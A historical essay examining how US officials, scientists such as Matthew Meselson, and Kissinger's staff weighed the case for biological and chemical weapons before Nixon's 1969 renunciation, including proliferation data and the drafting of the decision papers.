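Wheeler said that the plant at Pine Bluff could start production within 30 days, but would take two to three years to reactivate if the government closed it. No ally could fill the gap, because the American programme was the only one in the non-Communist world. Richard Pedersen of the State Department asked on 30 October whether adapting commercial plants in wartime could shorten the delay, and Vannoy agreed that it might. A more basic reply is that the delay would be dangerous only if the country needed germ weapons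 during that time, and it would still have nuclear weapons. The concern about delay did carry some weight with the civilians, though. Kissinger's State Department briefing notes on the defence-only option assumed that research and "the existing production facility in readiness" would let the country move quickly.

The United States knew very little about Soviet biological weapons. Edward Proctor of the CIA told the October meeting that the agency had information on Soviet and Warsaw Pact exercises with chemical weapons but none on exercises with biological ones. Vannoy said that without inspectors on the ground, the United States had "zero capability" to tell whether another country could produce such weapons. Wheeler concluded that giving them up would be a gamble, and a catastrophe if the United States then could not respond.

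The United States knew little about the Soviet biological weapons programme, and that seems to have worried people less than it should have. But if nuclear weapons already deterred the Soviet Union from using its biological weapons, a larger Soviet stockpile would not have made American biological weapons more useful. Poor intelligence was a better reason for vaccines, warning devices and more spying than for a stockpile, and every agency agreed that the country needed better defences and intelligence.

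The remaining argument was for incapacitating germs. Vannoy gave the example of American forces capturing an island. An agent that caused a high fever within two to four days, lasting a week to ten days, would let troops land while the defenders were ill. The interagency report added attacks on rear areas and isolated pockets of troops as possible uses, and suggested that such weapons might sometimes be more humane than conventional ones. The United States had no effective chemical incapacitant, so biological agents were its only capability of this kind.

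The redundancy argument does not answer this, because nuclear weapons cannot capture an island with its people and buildings intact. The other agencies rejected the idea because most countries would consider first use illegal and the enemy might mistake the germs for lethal ones. When Kissinger asked whether the germs might kill people who were already weak, Vannoy acknowledged that some children, elderly people and sick people would probably die. With Nixon present, Kissinger said that the country's existing incapacitant was "lethal to anyone without two nurses". The landing would also have to wait for the disease to take hold, and the enemy would have to have no protection and no way to escalate. There may have been such enemies, but the United States had plenty of other ways to defeat them.

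Later in the meeting on 18 November, Wheeler softened his position. He told Nixon that "we don't feel as strongly about BW as about CW" and that the Joint Chiefs would like a minimal research programme directed at defence. He may have been conceding biological weapons to protect the stronger case for chemical ones, but either way the military's chief advocate did not treat biological weapons as essential.

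### Why chemical weapons survived the same review

Opponents of gas also used the redundancy argument, saying that nuclear weapons were enough to deter a chemical attack and that the nuclear threat might be more credible if the United States had no gas to use instead. Meselson told Fulbright that chemical weapons were no better than germs for strategic purposes among nuclear powers. Yet Nixon kept lethal chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation, mostly because of how they would affect a battle.

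| | Lethal germs | Nerve gas |
|---|---|---|
| Time before victims fall ill | Days | Often seconds |
| Main military use | Against populations over large areas | Against troops in battle |
| Protection needed | A mask, given warning | A mask and cumbersome clothing |
| Likely result of retaliating in kind | A late epidemic with no clear military purpose | Both armies have to fight in protective clothing |

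Protective suits slow soldiers down and tire them. If one side uses gas and the other cannot retaliate with it, the victims have to fight in suits while their attackers may be able to move more freely. If both sides have gas, each can force the other into suits, and Meselson thought that neither would then gain a major advantage, so starting a gas war would be pointless. Slow-acting germs that a mask keeps out would be much less effective at forcing soldiers into suits.

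Meselson accepted that this was an argument for having lethal gas if the enemy had it, but he thought it was open to serious challenge. Any use of gas could encourage other countries to acquire both chemical and biological weapons. He also warned that a few days of nerve gas warfare in Europe could kill tens of millions of civilians.

In support, Wheeler said that no country had ever started using gas against another that had it, citing Italy's use of gas in Africa and Egypt's in Yemen. The pattern fits deterrence, but there are few cases and states may have held back for other reasons. Germany did not use its nerve gas in the Second World War, even though the Allies had nothing comparable.

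The National Security Council staff also had doubts about the case for gas. It depended on a war in Europe that went beyond conventional weapons but stopped short of nuclear ones, and the staff complained that nobody had properly considered how likely this was, or how useful gas would be once nuclear weapons were used. Proctor reported that Soviet exercises combined chemical and nuclear weapons, with chemical weapons taking a declining share. Kissinger thought it "inconceivable" that the United States would rely on gas if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe.

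The existing chemical force was also inadequate by the Joint Chiefs' own standard. Vannoy told the National Security Council meeting in October that an adequate force would need eight tons per division per day. According to Kissinger's State Department notes, preparing for full-scale chemical retaliation would cost at least $2 billion to $3 billion and require at least tripling the stocks overseas. The Secretary of Defense's office thought deterrence needed much less, because an enemy could not be sure what the United States had. By that reasoning, a small stock of biological weapons would also have had some deterrent value, but the civilians do not seem to have applied it there. They judged biological weapons more strictly than chemical ones, though the two did differ in their use on the battlefield.

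Incapacitating chemicals had no such role in retaliation. The staff judged them, much like incapacitating germs, to be useful only for striking first against a weak enemy. Someone wrote a question mark beside that passage in the summary. On Kissinger's recommendation, Nixon extended the American promise of no first use to these chemicals. The promise still allowed research to continue in case a better agent was found.

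## The argument that American germ weapons helped weaker states

Meselson argued that keeping germ weapons did harm, because an American programme made it easier for much weaker countries to acquire weapons that could kill Americans in large numbers. His argument went further than the claim that germ weapons added almost nothing to a nuclear arsenal. Even if that claim was true, the United States could have kept a few with little downside, as the Joint Chiefs wanted.

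Meselson traced the idea to his visit to Fort Detrick in 1963. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he recalled that a colonel showed him a building about seven storeys high with false windows. The colonel said it was for making anthrax, which would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought the low price was the problem, because the United States should want strategic weapons to be "so expensive that nobody could afford them but us". He imagined a world in which hydrogen bombs cost a dollar each. He gave the same reasoning in Digital Watch's *Fireside chat with Dr Matthew Meselson* (2025).

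Meselson is recalling events from some sixty years earlier, and he gets some things wrong, such as connecting Ronald Reagan with the missile defence debate of 1969. But a more careful version of the argument already appears in the written statement that the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations printed with his testimony in 1969.

### Why the strongest state had most to lose

According to this argument, the United States led nearly every other country in the most expensive weapons, and a cheap weapon of mass destruction would cancel part of that lead. Meselson asked the senators to imagine the world 10 or 20 years later, with germs and gas treated as ordinary weapons. The United States might still lead in these weapons, but countries that had never been able to cause great devastation would now be able to, and Americans would be much worse off. In a newspaper article in the early 1970s, Meselson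 extended the point to wars that did not involve the United States, arguing that because these weapons were cheap and covered large areas, they could make wars of all kinds far deadlier.

Developing a new weapon takes much more skill and effort than reproducing an existing one, so small countries' access to germ weapons would depend heavily on what the great powers did first. Secrecy would prevent copying only for a time. Meselson expected the great powers to lead the way "unless they deliberately refrain".

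American possession also made the weapons respectable. Meselson thought a small country would be taking an extreme risk by threatening its enemies with germs unless large powers had already made it legitimate to own and display such weapons. The United States was helping to make them legitimate, because it had a production plant and had kept open the option of using some germs first.

Meselson argued in Scientific American's *Chemical and Biological Weapons* (1970) that possessing germ weapons would add "little, if anything" to American deterrence, while their spread would be a major threat to the United States and everyone else. The United States, as the strongest state, would therefore gain most if nobody had them.

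This conclusion depends heavily on the low estimate of military utility. If germ weapons were nearly useless to the United States, even a slight reduction in the chance of their spread was worth giving them up for. Meselson would have needed to show that renunciation would prevent a good deal of spread only if the weapons had been very useful. That may be why he could call his argument "irrefutable" with so little evidence about how other governments would react. But renunciation still had to reduce the chance of spread, and that reduction had to outweigh the loss of a hedge against technological surprise.

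Meselson also assumed that weaker states would want the weapons, and one of his answers to Fulbright supports this. Fulbright pressed him on what the United States should do if it lost its nuclear deterrent. Meselson replied that if the country had no other deterrent and faced a determined enemy, he would advise it to develop biological weapons. Many countries were permanently in something like that position. In writing about nerve gas, he did warn that a small state might end up less secure because its neighbours would arm themselves in the same way, and the same would apply to germs.

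### Cheap to copy, expensive to develop

At the hearing, Symington suggested that any angry country could let germs loose and "everybody starts dying". Meselson called this a widely held impression and said that a weapon with predictable effects required a sophisticated effort. Symington called Meselson's doubts about Switzerland and Israel the first optimism he had heard that week. Meselson added in his written statement that responsible military men could learn what they needed to know about such a weapon only from its use in war, and that a small power was unlikely to attempt one except perhaps as a deterrent threat.

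Yet in the same statement Meselson said that chemical and biological weapons, "once developed", were "exceedingly cheap, relatively easy to produce, and quick to proliferate". Without the words "once developed", the two passages would contradict each other. By his account, the expensive part was finding out what worked, and the United States had already paid for two decades of trials to do that. If he was right, germ weapons were more expensive for a country starting from nothing than the colonel at Fort Detrick had implied, but American results were more valuable to anyone who could obtain them.

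Other states had several ways to learn about some of the American work. In an interview with John Rezek for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about five years after the 2001 anthrax letters, Meselson said that the government had let its wartime scientists publish the basic technology soon after the Second World War. At the Senate hearing, Fulbright asked him whether the armed forces let visiting foreign officers inspect their chemical and biological facilities. Meselson answered yes, and the published transcript omits what followed.

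The early publications are also a problem for the argument. The basics had been in libraries for two decades, and ending the programme in 1969 could not make them secret again. Few people seem to have used them, either. Meselson told Rezek that the technology was fairly simple but that criminal and terrorist use had been very rare and small in scale.

One explanation is that written accounts leave out much of what people need to know. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that weapons programmes depend on hands-on skills, which specialists learn by working together and which documents convey poorly. *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* (Poor Toulabi, 2021) likewise says that it is difficult and costly to develop a dependable capability to cause mass casualties with germs. If they are right, even a stolen Fort Detrick report would have helped a weak state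 less than Meselson feared, because the state would still have lacked the people who did the work. But it would have learned that the weapons could work, which might matter more to a government still deciding whether to develop them.

In old age Meselson told Statecraft that the decision to have biological weapons was the "rate-limiting step", and that afterwards they were "not that difficult". This seems to reverse what he had told Symington, though he may have had different weapons in mind. In 1969 he was talking about a reliable weapon, and in the interview he made an exception for "very sophisticated ones".

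A weak state might settle for the cruder kind of weapon. If it only wants to frighten a stronger enemy, it needs the enemy to believe the weapon might work, but it doesn't need to predict how many people would fall ill. The need for testing was therefore a higher barrier for the United States, whose commanders wanted predictable results, than for the countries Meselson was worried about, so Symington's optimism was probably premature.

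### What the renunciation told other governments

By giving up its germ weapons, the United States could discourage other governments from seeking their own. It might persuade them that the weapons did not work, or show them that the most powerful country in the world had examined the weapons and did not want them.

The first message was probably false about cities. The secret Pacific trials had suggested that germ weapons could threaten whole urban populations, and Meselson's public writing did not claim otherwise. In Scientific American he repeated his military objections, but he also called lethal germs a "devastating threat" to people over large areas. The article included a comparison in which germs from a single bomber could affect up to 100,000 square kilometres, against 300 for a one-megaton nuclear bomb. A general in a country without nuclear weapons could have concluded from this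 that germ weapons were worth acquiring.

The trials were partly public knowledge. Meselson mentioned newspaper reports that the Defense Department was testing biological weapons in the South Pacific. Foreign governments could see that the United States thought the weapons worth testing, even though they did not have the results.

The second message could be true even if the weapons worked, so disclosing the trials could not refute it. Meselson seems to have had this message in mind when he wrote that the "spectacular gesture of renunciation" had made germ weapons much less likely to become a terrible menace. He later told Rezek that germ weapons might cause mass casualties and still leave their owner less secure, because of how other countries would react.

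This reasoning still has a gap. The United States could do without germ weapons because it had nuclear ones. A country with neither could agree that the United States had judged its own interests correctly and still decide that it needed germ weapons itself. Their redundancy for the United States gave Iraq or North Korea no reason to forgo them. The American renunciation could influence such countries only indirectly, by making germ weapons shameful to own and by making it easier for others to punish those who acquired them.

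The signalling argument is more persuasive about the harm done by continuing the programme. According to Meselson, the United States had a large factory for germ weapons although nobody had ever described a convincing situation in which it should use them. He told Statecraft that Fort Detrick had great trouble persuading any of the armed services to want one. Foreigners could see the factory but not this reluctance, so they might reasonably have concluded that American officers valued these weapons highly. Meselson made a similar complaint to Rezek about secret American research on defence against germs, which he said caused "a kind of psychological proliferation" by giving the impression that the United States was developing new agents.

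He came to think that even warnings could do harm, because they might interest someone who had never considered germ weapons. He told Statecraft that he had never written an article saying that the weapons were terrible and that people should worry about them, but this is hard to reconcile with what he published in 1970. A public campaign against a weapon has to explain why people should fear it, and he does not seem to have found a way to avoid that.

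### The "poor man's atomic bomb"

Others had worried about cheap germ weapons before Meselson did. Poor Toulabi quotes a warning, in a November 1945 report to the Secretary of War, that many countries, "large and small", could develop biological agents without vast expense. Writers were calling such weapons a "poor man's atomic bomb" by the late 1940s. The phrase became popular in the 1960s, when Egypt used gas in Yemen and governments were negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. U Thant wrote in 1968 that almost all countries might have access to chemical and biological weapons.

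Meselson recalled that when he asked the CIA in 1963 what other countries were doing, it had suspicions but "very little hard knowledge". During the Johnson years, the intelligence agencies produced a National Intelligence Estimate on the spread of chemical and biological weapons, which Mauroni includes in his collection. Meselson advised the senators to ask whether an intelligence figure referred to a possible, probable or confirmed capability, and how hard the agencies had tried to find out.

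In 1989 the director of the CIA told the Senate that at least ten countries were working to produce biological weapons. According to Poor Toulabi's dates, six were doing so, including the Soviet Union. He found that scholars and journalists had repeated a small number of allegations, many from American officials, until they were accepted as fact. Western governments long suspected Libya, for example, of having a germ programme, but British and American experts who inspected the country after 2003 found that none had existed.

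In an earlier dataset, Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang counted 16 states that had pursued biological weapons between 1945 and 2000 and 11 that had possessed them. Poor Toulabi counts ten and six, respectively, for 1946 to 2010. His figures could be too low because states hide these programmes, and he accepts that missing evidence does not prove a state innocent. He could not settle the case of China. But his count is probably the better of the two because he traced the allegations back to their origins.

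He also rejects the idea behind the phrase, that poor countries turn to germs and gas because they cannot afford nuclear weapons. He reran Horowitz and Narang's statistical analysis with his own data and found that states did not treat the weapons as substitutes. This result is weak evidence on its own because the data include so few germ programmes.

The size of the programmes is stronger evidence. The American programme employed about 3,400 people during the Cold War, and Iraq's employed about 100. Only the United States and the Soviet Union had programmes intended to kill on a nuclear scale and large enough to do it. Mauroni asks why, if chemical weapons were the poor man's atomic bomb, the two superpowers kept so many of them alongside vast nuclear arsenals, and the same question applies to biological weapons.

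### Programmes before and after 1969

Poor Toulabi's two lists overlap, and together they name eleven states.

| State | Period of activity | Furthest stage after 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union/Russia | Before 1946 to 2010 or later | Possession |
| United States | Before 1946 to 1972 | Possession |
| United Kingdom | Before 1946 to 1956 | Pursuit |
| Canada | 1942–1969 | Pursuit |
| France | 1948–1967 | Pursuit |
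| Israel | 1948 to 2010 or later | Possession |
| Egypt | 1958 to 2010 or later | Pursuit |
| North Korea | 1964 to 2010 or later | Pursuit |
| Iraq | 1974–1978, 1985–1991 | Possession |
| Rhodesia | 1976–1979 | Pursuit |
| South Africa | 1981–1993 | Possession |

Four countries started programmes between 1946 and 1969, or one every six years, and three between 1970 and 2010, or about one every fourteen years. Meselson would have predicted a slowdown like this, but seven cases are too few to establish one. Even if countries had started programmes at a steady rate throughout, there would have been nearly a one in four chance that at least four of the seven began before 1970.

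The number of programmes running at once looks less favourable. Four states other than the United States had programmes in 1970, and six did in the late 1980s. The number fell back to four after Iraq and South Africa stopped theirs.

Iraq comes closest to the weak state in Meselson's argument. The government shut down its first programme in 1978 after it made too little progress, which fits the view that know-how is a real barrier. Iraq tried again in 1985, and its officials later said that they had wanted a deterrent as a "stopgap measure" because nuclear weapons would take so long. That is almost exactly what "poor man's atomic bomb" implies, and it counts against Poor Toulabi's scepticism in at least one case. Meselson told Rezek that no state had adopted biological weapons as its strategic deterrent, but Iraq apparently intended to. It filled about 200 bombs and 25 missile warheads around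 the time it invaded Kuwait in 1990, though Poor Toulabi judges that this was barely a militarily significant stockpile and that the weapons were poorly suited to the purpose.

The white minority governments of South Africa and Rhodesia instead sought chemical and biological means of assassination, sabotage and fighting guerrillas. South Africa's two main laboratories had about 160 technical employees, few of whom knew of the offensive work. South Africa was building nuclear weapons in the same decade, so it did not need germs as a cheap replacement. Meselson's argument was about weapons that could devastate whole populations, and it hardly applies to a government that wants to poison individual opponents.

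All three countries started after the United States had stopped. The American decision to stop did not deter them, and they had no active American programme to copy, although they may have learned from what Americans had published. The four that started between 1946 and 1969 did so while the American programme was running, which fits the argument. But the dates alone do not show that any of the four was following the United States, and Poor Toulabi explains states' decisions mainly by their conflicts at home, their enemies abroad and the legal and moral pressures on them.

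### What changed because of the renunciation

Canada is the clearest case of American influence. Its offensive research was closely tied to the American programme, and it ended that research in 1969, partly because the United States had renounced the weapons. Other causes included Canada's fear of being implicated in the American effort and growing international support for a ban.

Other programmes ended for reasons that had little or nothing to do with Nixon. Britain stopped in 1956 and France in 1967, as their budgets and military priorities changed. Both chose to rely on nuclear weapons, which supports the claim that a nuclear power gains little from germ weapons, but they did so without an American example. Rhodesia and South Africa closed their programmes as white rule ended, partly to keep them from the incoming governments. Iraq lost its programme under United Nations supervision after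 military defeat. The Soviet Union kept and expanded its programme.

The renunciation also helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention, but Poor Toulabi finds that the treaty did not directly lead any state to give up a programme. He thinks it plausible that the treaty strengthened a norm against possession and so kept some states from starting one. If so, the treaty mainly affected governments that never began a programme, which leaves very little evidence of its effect.

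Meselson was more confident. He told Rezek that if the United States had gone on developing and testing germ weapons, it would have undermined efforts to establish a lasting norm against them, and the threat would have become much greater. He is convincing about the norm, since a country can hardly ask others to give up a weapon it is improving, but it is doubtful that the threat would have grown so much. The United States had run an offensive programme for a quarter of a century before Nixon acted, and the basic science had been in print for most of that time, yet only four new countries had followed. The renunciation therefore probably prevented fewer programmes than Meselson believed.

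## How the assessments reached the President in 1969

Nixon heard the case against biological weapons mainly through a formal policy review. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, had requested it, although his own department held the weapons. On 30 April 1969, the day Meselson testified to the Senate, Laird wrote to Kissinger that he was increasingly concerned about the chemical and biological programmes, the policy behind them and the government's public position. He wanted the National Security Council, the President's committee of senior defence and foreign policy officials, to consider the subject immediately.

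Kissinger replied on 9 May that he shared these concerns, and two weeks later he advised Nixon to order a study. He sent the order to the agencies on 28 May in *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (Kissinger, 1969). He asked about the weapons' utility, the foreign threat, the plans for using, testing and storing agents, the aims of research, the line between lethal and non-lethal agents, and arms control. The agencies were to set out the main issues and "the range of possible alternatives" by 5 September. He did not ask them for a recommendation, so whoever summarised the alternatives for Nixon would have a good deal of influence.

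The job went to the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, chaired by Ronald Spiers of the State Department. For this study, the group included the State and Defense Departments, the CIA, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the office of DuBridge, the President's science adviser. It divided the work among three working groups. The Defense Department therefore had to make its case in a report it did not control.

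The President's Science Advisory Committee carried out its own study at the same time. DuBridge sent its recommendations directly to Kissinger on 22 October, so Spiers's group could not weaken them. DuBridge's office also took part in the interagency study, which gave the scientists a second route to the White House. The Joint Chiefs had two routes as well. They could contribute through the Defense Department, and they had their own representative at the later meetings.

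### Disagreement inside the Pentagon

Laird closely watched what his department contributed. In August he told Warren Nutter, the assistant secretary for international security affairs, to include the views of every interested part of the department and to consult him while officials were still writing the papers on key issues. The Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a State Department guide to the documents, quotes Laird's handwritten addition: "I requested this study and I'm most interested in it".

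Nixon's officials disagreed. Two Pentagon papers contradicted each other, and Laird withdrew one of them. The Army, which ran the biological weapons programme, was not in the drafting group, so the people who knew most about the weapons had little direct say in how the report described them. This may be one reason why nobody seems to have cited the Pacific trials at the October meeting.

The department's contribution was also late. Spiers wrote to Kissinger about the delay, as did Morton Halperin of the National Security Council staff, and Kissinger moved the deadline to 5 October. On 8 October Laird's office surprised the other agencies with a new paper. An undated Defense Department paper in the file for the 30 October meeting may be the same one. By then, according to a National Security Council staff summary, Laird's office was recommending that the United States limit its biological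 programme to defensive research and keep a chemical deterrent.

Laird may have reached this view well before October. In a press statement during the review, reprinted by Mauroni, Laird called chemical weapons a deterrent but described the biological programme as research. He said the country needed this research for vaccines and treatment and to reduce the danger of technological surprise. He thought the programme's value as a deterrent was less clear, because a government might not be able to tell who had attacked it.

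The position of Laird's office mattered a great deal because if the Defense Department had been united in favour of germ weapons, the other agencies would have had to ask Nixon to overrule it on a military question. Instead, the Joint Chiefs were opposing their own Secretary. On 17 October Wheeler sent Laird a memorandum with the Chiefs' preferred policy, which was to make no promise against first use and to pursue vigorous research that would maintain offensive and defensive capabilities. Laird and his deputy saw the memorandum, but it did not change the recommendation.

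### Meselson and the private route

Kissinger also heard from scientists outside government, some of whom he knew from his years as a Harvard professor. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) says that he ran into Meselson, a Harvard colleague, at an airport after Nixon had asked him to look into the subject. The account is not very careful, since it also says, wrongly, that Nixon stopped all research.

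After the announcement, the *New York Times* exaggerated the friendship, calling Meselson a close friend of Kissinger's and his neighbour in Cambridge. Meselson wrote to Kissinger the next day that he would be glad if this were true, but he did not know where in Cambridge Kissinger had lived. Still, the two were on first-name terms, and Kissinger read what Meselson sent him or at least had his staff read it.

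Slater reported on the scientists' meeting of 25 July in a letter to Kissinger dated 25 August. The participants thought biological weapons added nothing to the nuclear deterrent, but that a limited chemical deterrent in Europe might be reasonable for the time being. Slater also passed on a proposal by James Russell Wiggins, a former ambassador to the United Nations. Wiggins suggested that the United States announce a unilateral ban on using, making, stockpiling and researching biological weapons, and reserve the right to answer a biological attack by any other means. Nixon adopted most of this proposal three months later, but kept defensive research.

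Kissinger answered on 10 September that the government's study was well under way and would consider the suggestions. Michael Guhin, a member of Kissinger's staff who was on the list of participants for the July meeting, may have been a more important link. Guhin later advised Kissinger on his talking points for the October meeting, outlined the position each agency would probably take, and attended the meetings of 30 October and 18 November. He could have brought the scientists' arguments into the White House papers without citing them, but the staff summary for October lists no author, so how much he used is hard to know.

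That September, Meselson himself contributed a 13-page paper, *The United States and the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, which is among the key documents in the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*. Guhin confirmed in a later note that Meselson had sent it to Kissinger during the review. Its title suggests that the paper was about the treaty rather than whether germ weapons were useful. Kissinger received the military argument in Meselson's Senate testimony, which Slater had enclosed with his letter.

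Meselson called Kissinger on the evening of the announcement and asked whether his paper had been useful. According to the White House record of the call, Kissinger said it had, because it showed people inside and outside the government working together. He added that they had done it quietly, which "made it hard to mobilize objection". The scientists at the July meeting had wanted a more open process, with a commission on the subject and a full debate before the government announced its position.

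Kissinger's answer is weak evidence that the paper had influence, since he was being polite and didn't name anything it had changed. The scientists' views on biological weapons matched the outcome, but so did the views of the President's science advisers and Laird's office. Meselson had less success with tear gas. He wanted the Geneva Protocol to rule out any chemical used to inflict casualties, but Nixon decided that it did not prohibit tear gas or herbicides in war. The private advice probably made Kissinger more confident in a conclusion he could also have reached from the official papers.

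### The meeting of 30 October

The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group submitted a 47-page draft on 15 October. It went to the Review Group, a committee of senior officials under Kissinger that decided what the full National Security Council would see. Kissinger's talking points from the State Department collection already noted what "seems to be general agreement" on a programme of defensive research alone, so he went into the meeting expecting only the Joint Chiefs to disagree.

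He began by regrouping the draft's 11 issues under three headings: biological warfare, chemical warfare, and the Geneva Protocol with tear gas and herbicides. This separated biological from chemical weapons, as Laird had wanted since the summer, when he told his staff to stop using the term "CBW". It also meant that biological weapons, which had the fewest defenders, would be considered on their own.

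The minutes of the National Security Council committee show that the most difficult discussion about biological weapons concerned research. Vannoy said that the country would need offensive weapons to test its defences, and he agreed when Kissinger asked whether purely defensive research would then be pointless. Nutter thought it was hard to separate offensive from defensive research. Proctor suggested that a defensive programme would not prepare for mass production. McRae said that it would generally leave out engineering development, which makes quick production possible. Kissinger concluded that a defensive programme would have to include enough offensive work to make the defensive work meaningful.

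Later in the meeting, he identified two issues for the National Security Council: whether to do both offensive and defensive research or only defensive, and whether to keep production facilities. He did not include whether to keep the weapons, although that choice reappeared in the written options.

The group ordered seven changes to the draft, including a clearer distinction between offensive and defensive research. It did not order a fuller statement of the case for biological weapons, though Vannoy had said the Joint Chiefs wanted a better balance. Richard Pedersen had warned that some of the Chiefs' proposed changes would cause trouble for the State Department.

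### From the report to the decision paper

The revised report, dated 10 November, was 51 pages long and went to the members of the National Security Council two days later. It listed arguments for and against each policy without choosing between them. On 17 November Kissinger sent Nixon a much shorter paper called "Issues for Decision", which gave a recommendation on each question. He told Nixon he needed to read only this paper and his talking points. The full report was in a separate book of background material.

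The paper gave four options for biological weapons:

- keep both lethal and incapacitating weapons
- keep incapacitating weapons only
- do offensive and defensive research, with no weapons
- do defensive research only, and protect against technological surprise

Kissinger recommended the last option, with just enough offensive research to guard against surprise. He told Nixon that every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported this option. Comparing his paper with the report by the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group shows how the arguments changed as he shortened them.

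| Subject | Interagency report | Kissinger's decision paper |
|---|---|---|
| Technological surprise | A reason to keep lethal weapons, and a drawback of defensive research alone | A reason to limit the programme to research |
| Cost | Keeping the option would cost very little extra | No mention |
| Control | Uncertain, but a footnote says tests suggest it is possible outside a strategic attack | Uncertain, and so is effectiveness |
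| Nuclear weapons | No mention among the arguments on germs | The first reason for giving up the weapons |
| Incapacitating germs | Possibly useful in several operations, and sometimes more humane than conventional weapons | Possibly useful in operations such as an amphibious invasion |

The interagency report said that limiting research to defence "would increase the hazard of technological surprise" compared with doing both offensive and defensive research. The most important change was that Kissinger's shorter paper included protection against surprise in its description of the defensive option. A President who read only that paper would not have learned that the report listed a greater risk of surprise among the option's drawbacks. The report listed this drawback even though it assumed that a defensive programme would include some offensive work, so Kissinger's allowance for some offensive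 research does not by itself justify the omission.

Kissinger also combined the arguments for the two research options. The report gave separate advantages and drawbacks for each, but he presented only the case for keeping the weapons and a single case for research only. Nixon therefore saw no specific argument for the third option, under which the United States would have given up the weapons but kept more of the knowledge needed to make them again.

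Kissinger's paper also did not ask Nixon to decide what to do about production plants, even though Kissinger had named this as one of the two main issues on 30 October. The science advisers wanted to keep plants on standby.

Kissinger's summary was still reasonably fair for its length. It included the deterrence argument, the time needed to rebuild a capability and the dissent of the Joint Chiefs. He also gave Nixon the best argument for renunciation, the nuclear deterrent, which the report's own list had left out. But he tilted the summary towards his recommendation, and nearly all the omissions weakened the case against it.

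### The meeting of 18 November

Kissinger and Laird had largely settled the matter before the National Security Council met. On the evening of 17 November, Laird told Kissinger by telephone that people could support biological research, but that biological warfare "cannot be supported by anyone". When they spoke again shortly before noon the next day, Laird said he did not think of biological warfare as a strategic weapon, and Kissinger agreed that the country should keep research for defence. Spiers had meanwhile urged William Rogers, the Secretary of State, to support Laird's position.

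The meeting lasted an hour and 43 minutes and covered biological weapons, chemical weapons, tear gas and the Geneva Protocol. Nixon opened it by calling the subject one "about which we have little real knowledge". Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, then gave a briefing. In his prepared talking paper, he described American knowledge of Soviet capabilities and intentions as very limited.

Wheeler spoke next and told Nixon that the Joint Chiefs believed the country must keep its stockpile and the option of producing more. After Kissinger presented the options, DuBridge questioned the value of germ weapons for retaliation, but more tentatively than in the advice he had sent in October. "The whole issue is not clear from the scientific side", he said. Nixon asked whether the British draft treaty would allow defensive research, and Rogers thought it could.

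At this point Wheeler gave way on germ weapons and asked for a minimal research programme, very close to what Kissinger had recommended. Laird had not yet spoken at the meeting, but Wheeler must have known his view. The exchange about the British draft may also have reassured Wheeler that defensive research would continue.

Laird then called for the United States to renounce biological warfare and continue immunisation and research. Rogers said there was "not really much disagreement". The minutes record no vote. Kissinger suggested that Nixon reflect for a day before issuing a decision.

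Records from 1969 show that the Joint Chiefs defended an offensive biological weapons capability in writing on 17 October, through Vannoy on 30 October and through Wheeler at the start of the final meeting. The records do not support the suggestion in some later accounts that the military had never minded losing the weapons. Meselson, for example, recalled in old age that Fort Detrick had struggled to persuade any of the armed services to want a biological weapon, and the Nixon Foundation says that the National Security Council overwhelmingly agreed that the weapons were unnecessary.

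But Meselson's recollection may well be accurate. The leaders of an armed service can object to giving up the option of a weapon even when the service doesn't want to buy or use it. Wheeler backed down quickly, which suggests that his objection was sincere but not very strong. He fought harder for chemical weapons, and Nixon let him keep those.

### The terms of the decision

Nixon announced his decision on 25 November, and Kissinger sent the agencies a top secret National Security Council memorandum dated the same day. Under it, the United States would renounce the use of lethal biological weapons and all other methods of biological warfare, including incapacitating agents. Laird was to recommend how to dispose of the stocks. The CIA would keep watching other countries' programmes, and a committee of under secretaries would review the American programme every year.

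The memorandum limited the biological programme to research and development for defensive purposes, but did not rule out research into "those offensive aspects" of biological agents needed to determine what defences the country required. The clause on offensive research came from the discussion on 30 October, and there was a good case for it, since nobody can design a vaccine or a detector without knowing something about the threat. But it omitted the limits Proctor and McRae had suggested on preparing for mass production and on engineering development. The memorandum also did not mention the plant at Pine Bluff.

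In his simpler public statement, Nixon said that the United States would confine its biological research to "defensive measures such as immunization and safety measures", and did not mention the offensive aspects. In his spoken remarks, quoted in Issues in Science and Technology, he renounced "deadly biological weapons that either kill or incapacitate". The wording was odd, but it made clear that he was giving up both lethal and incapacitating weapons.

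Nixon credited the President's Science Advisory Committee with helping the review, but his stated reasons differed from those at the top of Kissinger's paper. He left out the nuclear deterrent and warned of epidemics, which DuBridge had raised in the final meeting but Kissinger's paper had not mentioned.

Nixon also promised that the decision would not leave the country vulnerable to surprise, because American intelligence would keep watching other countries' programmes. But according to the paper Helms had taken into the meeting a week earlier, the intelligence agencies knew little about the Soviet programme.

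## How much the expert case mattered beside politics

Kissinger gave Nixon military reasons for renouncing germ weapons, but Nixon also had political reasons. He was under attack at home and abroad over Vietnam, and Congress was restricting the chemical and biological programmes. He could also present himself as a man of peace by giving up a whole class of weapons. He would have had these political reasons even if the scientists had been wrong about the weapons.

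Advice causes a decision if the President would have chosen differently without it. If he already leans towards the decision, advice may only make it easier, for example by leaving opponents with few arguments. Sometimes a President acts for other reasons and uses the experts' findings to explain the decision publicly. These roles are hard to distinguish using the records of one decision, but comparing it with two others helps. President Johnson received much the same scientific advice as Nixon and took no action. In February 1970 Nixon gave up all toxin weapons, although his science adviser wanted to keep some of them as an option.

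### The same advice under Johnson

Johnson's officials had been trying since November 1963 to agree on a policy for chemical and biological weapons. The Defense Department circulated a draft in December 1964 and the State Department another in May 1965. Adrian Fisher proposed a third in April 1966, in *Memorandum From the Deputy Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*. He thought both earlier drafts had neglected the danger that the weapons would spread, and he saw worrying signs in Israel, Egypt, Iraq and Indonesia. He wanted the United States to keep its policy of not using lethal agents first and to do nothing that would encourage other countries to acquire them. He did not suggest giving up the weapons, and he wanted any agreement on their spread to wait until there was one on nuclear weapons.

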